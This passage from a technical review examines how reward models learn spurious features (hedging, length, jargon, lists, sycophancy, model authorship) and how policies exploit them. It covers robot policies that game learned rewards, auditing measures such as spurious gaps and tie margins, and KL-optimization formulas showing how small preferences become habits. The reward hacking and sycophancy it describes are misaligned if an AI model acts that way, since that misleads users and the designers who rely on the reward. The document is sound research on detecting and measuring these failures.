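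The experiments compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. DPO learns from both responses. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked good or bad. None of the three methods uses a separate reward model. Each method was applied to nine task settings, two percentages and three Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, for a total of 162 trained models.

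The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over the three model sizes, first when 10% of pairs show the pattern and then when 90% do.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a set word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
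| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: the answer lies in the last 70 per cent of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: the preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: correct responses draw on three set words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

In the other two settings, both about instructions, SFT and KTO stayed below 1 per cent accuracy and DPO stayed below 14 per cent, so any harm would be hard to detect.

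Planting a word or a date made almost no difference. No average in those three rows changed by more than 2.4 points, and most of the changes were increases. The large losses came from restricting the data. When nearly every preferred response was "no answer", SFT lost three quarters of its accuracy. In that setting, KTO's accuracy fell from 29.7 to 6.9 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 34.1 to 31.2 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter model.

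The results don't show that the models ignored the words and dates. Shuieh and colleagues measured whether the answers were right but not how often the planted feature appeared in them, and a model that adds a date to every answer can still be accurate. Some of the features were also weak tests. Most English sentences already contain "the" or "in", so a model could hardly use them more. In the sample pair for the date setting, the preferred response gives a date because the question is when the motorcycle racer Marc Márquez made his championship debut.

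Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in maths and SFT in questions about documents. That conclusion rests partly on absolute accuracy, which doesn't measure sensitivity to the planted pattern. SFT was far less accurate than the other methods in maths, but its accuracy went up when the pattern became more common. The training settings also differed, with SFT making three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002 and DPO making one at 0.000003. DPO's accuracy on documents is between 30.1 and 31.1 per cent in seven of its eight averages, whatever the planted pattern. That could be robustness, or training may have changed the models very little. Scores from before training would distinguish the two, but the results don't include them. Each combination also has only one trained model, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

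### Two rules that fit the training data equally well

A feature can also coincide with the right answer in every training pair. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, built such a case from lists of food. They collected 100 items in each of five categories: desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. Each prompt lists four items from one category and one from another, and the correct response names the odd one out.

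Suppose the four matching items are always desserts in training. "Choose the item that doesn't fit" and "choose the item that isn't a dessert" then pick the same response every time. The rules give different results on a list of four fruits and one sauce, where the second rule fits all five items.

Wu and Choudhury trained reward models based on Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, on 1,000 lists from one category and tested them on another. Across the 20 combinations of training and test category, the reward models chose the right item 31.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 9.1 per cent, for a model trained on fruits and tested on snacks, to 70.8 per cent, for one trained on vegetables and tested on fruits.

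Wu and Choudhury attribute the low scores to the rule "not the training category". Given a test list with four fruits, a model that had learned only "not a dessert" would guess when the fifth item was a sauce, a vegetable or a snack, and would rank the correct response last when it was a dessert. If those four categories are equally common, the model's accuracy would be 15 per cent. The reward models averaged 31.8 per cent, about twice that, so they had learned something more than the literal rule.

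Even the best results may come from a spurious rule. Vegetables resemble fruits more than sauces, desserts or snacks do. A reward model trained on vegetables could therefore score items by how unlike a vegetable they are. This rule would find the odd item among fruits unless that item was a vegetable, and could reach 75 per cent accuracy, close to the observed 70.8. High accuracy on a new category therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended rule, particularly when the new category resembles the old one.

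The paper mainly studies DIAL, a training method that uses unlabelled examples from the new category. While the reward model learns from the labelled lists, a second network tries to distinguish its internal representations of the two categories. The reward model is also trained to make this as hard as possible, which encourages representations that depend more on an item's role in the list and less on which food it is. DIAL raised the average to 55.9 per cent and improved on ordinary training in all 20 combinations. Unlabelled examples can therefore help to choose between rules that fit the labels equally well.

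They don't guarantee the right choice. Wu and Choudhury describe a case where the training lists contain fruits with an odd vegetable and the new lists contain vegetables with an odd fruit. The model could represent the two kinds of food similarly and keep the rule "not a fruit". They suggest using more varied unlabelled data to fix this.

### Earlier experiments with robots and grid worlds

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which named reward misidentification, tested for it on simulated robot tasks that already had a correct reward function. A program used that function to label pairs of robot runs, so the labels were error-free. The reward models learned from up to 52,326 pairs. Their inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward, along with irrelevant readings such as joint angles.

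| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the poor policy a higher score than the good one. The policies had optimized their reward successfully, and the fault was in the reward.

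In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The spoon almost always approached from the front in the training runs, so the signed difference in position predicted the labels about as well as the distance did. The reward model learned the signed difference, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast arm movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data. The policy folded the arm and spun it faster than in any training run. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward model had learned the wrong function of it.

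The feeding reward failed even with error-free labels and full information, because the data covered too few situations to distinguish a distance from a signed difference. Increasing the number of pairs of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding policy's success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent, but raised the scratching policy's only from 0 to 1.3 per cent. In another task, making a simulated cheetah run, the larger dataset corrected the learned reward. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

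Accuracy on new pairs did little to reveal these problems. The researchers also simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator, including one who mislabels a tenth of the pairs. Two of the four produced reward models that were at least as accurate on new pairs as those trained on perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse. The test pairs come from the same kind of runs as the training pairs, so a feature that is misleading elsewhere still predicts the labels in the test pairs.

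*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark whose misleading correlations were designed in advance, whereas most of those in the robot data arose from the way the robots moved. It has six tasks in which an agent moves around a small grid. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded runs go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, although an agent can get still water by stopping anywhere. The other three tasks use position or colour. In one, the agent must fetch a key, and most keys in training are yellow while most other objects are not. The misleading arrangement appears with 90 per cent probability in training and disappears in testing.

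The results of standard preference learning varied widely between runs. In a task with still water as the planted signal and a strip of lava to cross, the policy's average true return over five runs was 8.70, with a standard deviation of 12.83. According to Chen and colleagues, the differences between methods come mainly from how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal. A single training run can therefore miss the problem. The three runs in the hedging experiment all started from the same language model, so they may be weak evidence of how often other models would learn the same reward.

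Chen and colleagues also tried a different way of collecting comparisons, called IMPEC, which chooses the recorded run whose rank would be most informative and places it in a single ordering of all the runs so far. The annotator may declare two runs equally good. With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average return on the lava task to 17.65 and cut the standard deviation to 1.97. Every method did poorly on a task about going to the right door. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence for IMPEC's advantage not particularly strong, and they expect the method to be sensitive to annotators' mistakes.

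### From planted signals to natural data

In the hedging experiment, labels on a small share of tied pairs were probably enough to change how a policy writes and to make it follow instructions less well. The usual statistics don't show how often this happens in ordinary data, because they don't reveal how many labels follow a secondary signal. In WebGPT, for example, the longer response wins 55.7 per cent of comparisons. Annotators could have produced that rate by choosing by length in 11.4 per cent of pairs and by something unrelated to length in the rest, but they could also have produced it without ever considering length.

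Knowing the share of such labels would not be enough to determine their effect on the reward, because they have the most influence on ties. Viswanathan and colleagues put every hedging label on a tie, whereas an annotator who likes long answers probably favors them in all sorts of pairs. The hedging experiment is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical dataset.

Natural features also occur together. A longer answer usually has more examples, more formatting and more qualifications, and a reward model may spread its weight over all of them. Experiments that plant one feature at a time do not show how the model would divide that weight, or whether removing one feature would shift its weight to the others.

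Planted data can still help with natural data, because researchers can use it to test their measures of reliance. Before applying a measure to a reward model with an unknown history, they can apply it to two models trained on labels they wrote themselves. If the measure showed no more reliance on hedging in the 80/20 reward model than in the 90/10 one, they would have little reason to trust it on a model trained on human preferences.

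## Measuring what existing reward models have learned

Anyone with access to a reward model can use it to score any response. In an audit, the auditor fixes a set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution, scores them all, and checks how the scores vary with some feature. The aim is to measure the model's reliance on the feature, which is how much the score changes with that feature when other features stay the same. The available measures differ mainly in how well they hold those other features constant.

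### Controlled edits

The most direct method is to change one feature of a response and score it again. Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores to the four answers about Australia's capital:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Write $r_{ch}$ for a score, with $c=1$ for a correct answer and $h=1$ for a hedged one. The average effects of correctness and of hedging are

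$$\tfrac12\big[(r_{10}-r_{00})+(r_{11}-r_{01})\big]=\tfrac12(1.8+1.6)=1.7,$$

$$\tfrac12\big[(r_{01}-r_{00})+(r_{11}-r_{10})\big]=\tfrac12(1.1+0.9)=1.0.$$

The interaction is the difference that hedging makes to the value of being correct:

$$(r_{11}-r_{01})-(r_{10}-r_{00})=1.6-1.8=-0.2.$$

This reward model would score 100% on an ordinary accuracy test, because both correct answers outscore both wrong ones. Yet a policy would gain 1.0 points by adding "possibly", more than half of what it gains by getting the answer right. The interaction between hedging and correctness is small, so "possibly" adds about a point to correct and wrong answers alike. Designers who wanted hedging to express real doubt would want it to raise the score of a wrong answer and lower the score of a correct one.

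A real audit needs many responses in each cell and a way to edit one feature without changing the others. Inserting "possibly" is easy, but making an answer vaguer or more flattering requires a rewrite, usually by another language model, which may also fix typos or add details.

### Five features in rewritten answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made controlled edits to five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both texts would have the side effects of rewriting.

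They did this for 100 questions per feature and scored the pairs with four reward models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and all learned from the same public collection of preference data, Skywork. Three people also judged each pair. Let $y'_i$ be the version with more of the feature, $y_i$ the version with less, and $h_i = 1$ if most of the judges preferred $y'_i$. The two measures are

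$$\text{skew}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}[r(y'_i)>r(y_i)],\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[r(y'_i)>r(y_i)]-h_i\,\big|.$$

Skew is how often the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often it contradicts the human majority, which happened in 39.4 per cent of cases across the five features.

That average combines very different results. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and lists had the lowest rate of conflict of the five features. Models and people also preferred the sycophantic version at similar overall rates, but often in different pairs, so the models contradicted the human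 majority on 40.6 per cent of pairs.

Conflict between the models and people exceeded 50 per cent on both jargon and vagueness. Given how often each preferred jargon, unrelated choices would have conflicted in about 49 per cent of pairs, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

Some of the conflict probably comes from the human judges, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. The rate for length was 71.9 per cent, which means the judges were unanimous in only about 16 per cent of the pairs. Judges picking at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would have been unanimous in about 14 per cent of the pairs that produced a winner. A reward model that contradicts one of these verdicts may therefore not be wrong. The comparison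 of overall rates is more reliable, because random errors in single verdicts would pull the human rate towards 50 per cent, not down to 33.7. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

The edits also sometimes change more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of lengthening, the longer answer about exercise adds that the activity should last at least 30 minutes a day, which is information and not padding. The appendix also prints the wrong instruction for removing list structure, one that asks the language model to remove agreeable language. This may only be a misprint, but if the researchers used that instruction, the results on lists mean little.

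### From imbalanced data to a biased score

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list, it was the preferred one 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by rewarding either feature, though rewarding jargon would lower it only slightly.

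They then correlated the difference in each feature with the preferences on the edited pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

The two correlations don't quite establish amplification. The −0.12 comes from people who judged the edited pairs, but the reward models learned from the Skywork labels, which may reflect different tastes. A model that reproduced the Skywork labels perfectly could still disagree with the new judges. A better test would compare how much the reward model and the original annotators rely on jargon in the same edited pairs, but the original annotators would have to judge those pairs.

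### The spurious gap

Auditors who cannot edit responses can sort existing pairs instead. They put pairs where the better response has more of the feature in one group, and pairs where it has less in another. The spurious gap is the difference in accuracy:

$$G = P\big(r(w)>r(l)\mid \Delta s>0\big) - P\big(r(w)>r(l)\mid \Delta s<0\big),$$

where $w$ is the better response, $l$ the worse one and $\Delta s$ the difference in the feature. The neural network in Moya and colleagues' earlier paper had a gap of about 70 percentage points. The data needed are ordinary pairs with trustworthy quality labels.

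In the invented grid, the reward model gives a full point for hedging, but the gap is zero because it still ranks every pair correctly. The gap appears only when other variation in the scores is large enough to overturn the narrow leads. If scores within each cell vary with a standard deviation of 1, the correct answer wins 97 per cent of the time when it is the hedged one and 69 per cent of the time when the wrong answer is hedged, a gap of 28 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap is 5 percentage points. The reward model relies on hedging equally in all three cases.

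A gap can also appear when a model does not rely on length at all. If longer winners tend to be better by a wide margin and shorter winners by a narrow one, the pairs with longer winners are easier to judge. And if annotators judge partly by length, that group will include many pairs that any model that favors length will get right. Auditors can correct for the first problem by matching pairs on the size of the quality difference, but correcting for the second requires labels from another source.

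The nearest evidence from human preference data concerns the identity of the model that wrote a response. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a preference dataset, leaving each pair out of five of the runs. For each pair they compared the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice when the pair was in the training data with the probability when it was not:

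$$\text{memorization}=\mathbb{E}[\,p(w \text{ beats } l)\mid\text{in training}\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,p(w \text{ beats } l)\mid\text{held out}\,].$$

A large difference means the reward model gets the pair right only after seeing it. The researchers then trained a second network to predict these quantities from features of the responses. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors, to estimate how much each feature mattered.

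In PRISM, a dataset where users compared answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of memorization was which model had written the responses. The reward model's input didn't include the models' names, so it must have picked up on each model's style. It mostly favoured the same models as people did. When a usually preferred model had written the rejected response, the reward model did moderately worse on pairs from its training data and much worse on new ones. A spurious gap would summarize this pattern, with authorship as the feature, but Verhoeven and colleagues report Shapley values rather than a pair of accuracies.

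Which model wrote an answer is a reasonable clue to its quality, since better models write better answers. The clue fails when a good model writes a bad answer in its usual style, and a policy can presumably learn the style without the quality. Length was a similar clue. The pairs that the reward models had to memorize included many where people preferred a very short answer, sometimes a single word, and on new pairs the models defaulted to favouring the longer answer.

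The second dataset, Community Alignment, has answers from only one language model, so authorship could not affect the results. The reward models did much worse on new pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their topics or their English. The researchers think the reward models memorized something about this group from their prompts and preferences.

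These reward models had only a billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately trained them for three passes over the data, although one pass gave the best accuracy on new pairs. Some of the memorization therefore comes from the experimental setup. A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects.

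### Correlation and regression on an audit distribution

Comparing the average scores of hedged and plain responses can be misleading, because the audit responses may have the same correlations as the training data. Suppose that of 100 audit responses, 40 are correct and hedged, 40 are wrong and plain, 10 are correct and plain, and 10 are wrong and hedged. If a reward model ignores hedging and gives 2.0 to every correct answer and 0.2 to every wrong one, the hedged responses average 1.64 and the plain ones 0.56. Hedging would seem to raise the score by more than a point, but removing the hedges would not change any response's score.

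The usual remedy is a regression that includes both features:

$$r(x,y)=\alpha_x+\beta_q\,q(x,y)+\beta_s\,s(x,y)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $q$ is quality, $s$ is the other feature, and $\alpha_x$ absorbs whatever is common to all responses to prompt $x$. The coefficient $\beta_s$ is the linear reliance on the feature. On the 100 responses, the regression correctly gives 1.8 for correctness and 0 for hedging. For the reward model in the grid, on the same responses, it gives 1.7 for correctness and 1.0 for hedging, matching the controlled edits. The simple comparison of averages gives 2.0 for hedging.

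A regression can handle dozens of features at once without rewriting any responses, but errors in the labels can bias its coefficients. If a tenth of the auditor's correctness labels are wrong at random, the regression on the hedging-blind reward model gives coefficients of 1.2 for correctness and 0.5 for hedging, because it attributes to hedging some of the quality that the auditor failed to record. A reward model that measures quality noisily makes the same mistake. A linear regression can also miss features that raise the score only in moderation. If one hedge raises the score and five lower it, the coefficient can be near zero.

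### Feature imprint

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) ran such a regression on the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled whether each text had each of 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers call each coefficient the feature's imprint. Because they did not change the texts, the imprint is a correlational estimate with controls.

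They compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both were trained on data on web answers, summaries and instructions, and one was also trained on HH-RLHF.

| Imprint on the score | Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones whose other labels were the same, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The comparison between the two models is the most useful part of the study, because a single audit cannot show whether a preference existed before the training in question. The extra data apparently reversed the sign of the effect for harmlessness and nearly halved the reward for eloquence.

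The second reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26 per cent of the pairs. Eight per cent were pairs that the first model had ranked correctly. On the pairs that both models got wrong, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent on the pairs that both got right. Perhaps many of the human labels in the first group are mistakes. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may also make the same error in judging harmlessness, such as taking a polite tone for a safe answer. In that case the imprint of 2.09 would partly measure politeness. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model to judge another risks circularity, and they found that some labels changed when a different model did the labelling.

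Another limitation is that the imprints of the target features rest on a minority of the data, probably the more clear-cut cases. Each prompt has only two responses and its own constant, so a feature's coefficient comes from the pairs where its label differs between the responses. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference between the two responses in 73 per cent of the pairs.

Revel and colleagues followed up the regression with a rewriting test. They had a small language model, Mistral 7B, change the style of 1 per cent of the pairs, and kept those where the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human labels dropped from 74 to 71 per cent. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred response became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer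 rose by 13 per cent. Eloquence had a clear imprint in the regression but no significant effect in this test. The much smaller sample in the rewriting test may fully explain that difference.

### The margin on ties

A tie removes the need to control for quality. The margin on a tie is

$$m=r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B),$$

and any margin other than zero comes from something besides the primary objective. Moya and colleagues average the squared margins over $N$ held-out ties to get what they call the counterfactual energy:

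$$E_{\text{cf}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}m_n^2.$$

The grid has two ties: correct plain against correct hedged, and wrong plain against wrong hedged. Their margins are 0.9 and 1.1, so the energy is (0.9² + 1.1²)/2 = 1.01. Squaring keeps opposite margins from cancelling. A reward model that adds a point for hedging in half the ties and deducts a point in the other half has an average margin of zero but an energy of 1.

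The auditor needs only the ties and one pass of the reward model over each response, with no list of spurious features. The margin also shows where a correction would have an effect. In the linear setting that Moya and colleagues analyse, training on a tie with its winner assigned at random pushes the weights in proportion to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the margin, so a tie with a zero margin has no effect on them.

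An example from Viswanathan and colleagues gives an idea of how large these margins can get. The prompt is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. Skywork V1, a widely used open reward model, gave these scores:

| Answer | Won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
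| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | Nothing | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | Nothing | −21.9 |

Djokovic and Farah are equally good answers, but their scores differ by 18 points, nearly the whole range. Farah scores below Jack Sock, a wrong answer. Fame might explain Djokovic's lead, or the model may treat "winner" as "singles champion". But Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, and their scores still differ by 6.5 points.

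The margin therefore shows that something other than correctness affects the score, but not what it is. Doubling every score quadruples the energy without changing any ranking, so comparing the energies of two reward models requires first putting their scores on a common scale. When the ties come from editing, as they do in Moya and colleagues' work, the energy reflects only the features that the edits changed.

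### Specificity and discriminative ability

Viswanathan and colleagues turned the same idea into a pair of percentages. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response and $\epsilon$ a tolerance, below which a difference in reward counts as no difference. Discriminative ability and specificity are

$$D(\epsilon)=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\epsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\big),$$

$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon)=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\big).$$

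A reward model needs to do well on both discriminative ability and specificity. One that gave every response the same score would have perfect specificity and no discriminative ability. In the invented grid, with a tolerance of 10 per cent of the range of scores (0.27 points), every correct answer beats every wrong one by enough to count, so discriminative ability is 100 per cent. Neither of the two expected ties is scored as a tie, so specificity is zero.

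To measure existing reward models, they used the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025). Most prompts in the benchmark have one correct response and three incorrect ones, but those in the Ties subset can have several correct responses. The subset has 102 prompts, going by the counts in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). The benchmark's own score for this subset has two parts. The first is how often all the correct responses outscore all the incorrect ones. The second is how often the lowest-scoring correct response leads the highest-scoring incorrect one by more than the spread among the correct responses. The grid passes the first test but fails the second, because its lead of 0.7 is smaller than its spread of 0.9.

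The table gives the results for four reward models, with the scores used as they come:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct above all incorrect | Lead exceeds spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 42.4 | 99.0 | 52.0 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 45.2 | 88.2 | 46.1 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 41.4 | 83.3 | 44.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 35.4 | 68.6 | 20.6 |

Skywork V1 almost never prefers a wrong answer, but its scores for equally good responses differ by more than the tolerance in 57.6 per cent of cases. Scores drawn uniformly at random from the whole range would differ by more than a 10 per cent tolerance about 81 per cent of the time. All four reward models do better than that, but by less than their near-perfect ability to tell good responses from bad ones might suggest. Viswanathan and colleagues respond by grouping scores into a few levels.

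A reward model can easily have near-perfect accuracy and low specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues show this with a reward that equals true quality plus noise of at most half a quality level in either direction. This reward never ranks a better response below a worse one, so it would get a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only pairs of unequal quality. But its specificity at a tolerance of $\epsilon$ levels is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$, which is zero when the tolerance is zero.

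The percentages depend on choices such as the tolerance and the set of responses. Viswanathan and colleagues set the tolerance at 10 per cent of the range of scores for each prompt because that value was the most favourable to the unmodified rewards in most settings. Adding a line of gibberish with a score of −10 to the grid widens this range from 2.7 to 12.9 points, so gaps of up to 1.29 count as ties. Specificity then rises from zero to 50 per cent and discriminative ability falls to 83 per cent, although the reward model has not changed.

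They also count all the rejected responses to a prompt as equally bad. This is fair for the Wimbledon question, since Sock and Hingis are both wrong. In general, though, a nearly correct response is better than nonsense, and a reward model that scores it higher gets a lower specificity score for a sensible judgment. Some of the 57.6 per cent is therefore probably not a fault. It would help to have the figure for correct responses alone.

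### Finding a feature nobody was looking for

Most of these measures start with a feature that somebody already suspects. In the case described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), suspicion arose only after users and employees noticed that the company's language models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI looked for the cause in its training rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that stood out was one designed to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that ChatGPT users could select. It favoured the outputs containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

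Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks invite both goblins and high scores, but the outputs may still differ in other ways. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more whimsical throughout than one without, and the reward was for whimsy, so the word itself might add nothing to the score. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a dull word in the same outputs and scoring them again, but its account mentions no such test. The account also doesn't give the size of the effect or specify whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs.

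A policy can learn to write about goblins whether the reward model favors the word itself or whimsy in general, so the distinction may not have mattered much for OpenAI's purposes. It does matter for the repair, because filtering the word out of the data should help if the reward model favors the word, but if it favors whimsy, the policy may produce other creatures or jokes instead.

Auditors can also search for features without naming them first. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses. This type of network breaks down a model's internal representation into a small number of recurring patterns, which GPT-5 then described in words. With this method, they found that very short preferred answers were typical of the pairs their reward models had to memorize. Auditors can then use controlled edits to determine which of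 these candidate features affect the score.

Even a clean edit does not show where the preference came from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, differ in their values from those built on Google's Gemma. The researchers scored every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt and examined the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They found the same differences in the probabilities that the base models assigned to text before any reward training. A reward model may therefore favour a kind of wording that was balanced in its preference data, in which case correcting the data would be the wrong fix.

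An audit also covers only the responses it contains, so it cannot certify that a remedy has worked. The grid measures how much a single "possibly" changes the reward. A policy in training will eventually produce answers with ten, and the tenth might add another full point, add nothing, or lower the reward.

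## Policies trained on a mixed reward

An audit measures a reward model's preferences in points, such as 1.7 for a correct answer and 1.0 for a hedged one. How often a policy trained on those scores hedges also depends on how often the starting model hedged and how strong the KL penalty is.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

In symbols, the optimal policy under the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

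where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If a feature adds $b$ points and is independent of everything else that affects the score, training multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{b/\beta}$. Halving $\beta$ squares this multiplier.

Suppose the starting policy is correct 60 per cent of the time and hedges 10 per cent of the time, independently. With weights of 1.7 and 1.0, the optimal policies are:

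| | Correct | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 10% |
| $\beta=1$ | 89% | 23% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 97.8% | 45% |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 99.99% | 94% |

Once a policy nearly meets the primary objective, further optimization mainly increases the secondary feature. Correctness accounts for 65 per cent of the gain in average reward between the starting policy and $\beta=0.5$. From $\beta=0.5$ to $\beta=0.2$, hedging accounts for 93 per cent of the gain, because almost no wrong answers remain.

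A much smaller weight has the same effect under a weaker penalty. If hedging earned only 0.2 points, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.05$ would still hedge 86 per cent of the time.

Correctness never falls in this model, although it did in the hedging experiment. It can fall only if the secondary feature conflicts with correctness, or if the policy can keep adding the feature until it does. Suppose each "possibly" earns a point, and more than three put an answer over its word limit. The best answer within the limit scores 1.7 + 3 = 4.7. An answer with five hedges breaks the instruction but scores 5.0, so a strongly optimized policy will produce that one.

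The formula also describes the end point of training, which real runs seldom reach. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used an initial penalty coefficient of 0.01 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Under the formula, a preference of 0.1 points for a feature would then multiply its odds by 22,000. But they trained for a single pass over the data, so the length of training probably limited the drift more than the penalty did.

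### Lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues planted a preference in the training data and traced its effect through the reward model to the policy. They first removed every response with a list from the training pairs. The resulting reward model preferred the version with a list in 51 per cent of test pairs whose responses were otherwise identical. When pairs favouring lists made up 0.7 per cent of the data, that figure rose to 77.5 per cent. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

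Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used lists and bold text heavily. It was then trained with DPO on its own responses, labeled by the reward models. Its use of both increased with every reward model, including the one trained without lists.

Zhang and colleagues started from a model that used lists and bold text less heavily, and compared ordinary DPO with an iterative version that generates and labels new responses in each of three rounds. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative version used this formatting about as much as ordinary DPO did after 60,000, and by the end it used considerably more. PPO also ended up using more of it than ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to online methods being better at finding what the reward model scores highly.

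The penalty may also be part of the explanation. In each round of iterative DPO, the previous round's policy became the reference model, so the penalty no longer covered changes made in earlier rounds. If every round reached its optimum, three rounds at a given $\beta$ would be equivalent to one round at $\beta/3$. In the hedging example at $\beta=0.5$, the policy would hedge 45 per cent of the time after the first round, 86 per cent after the second and 98 per cent after the third.

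The increase in lists is harder to explain, because the reward model gave responses nearly the same score with or without them. A possible explanation comes from an analysis of sycophancy towards users with mistaken beliefs.

### The condition for agreement to rise

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same optimal policy. (They write $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so their $\beta$ is $1/\beta$ in the formulas here.) Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has some behaviour and 0 otherwise. Optimization then changes the frequency of the behaviour by

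$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

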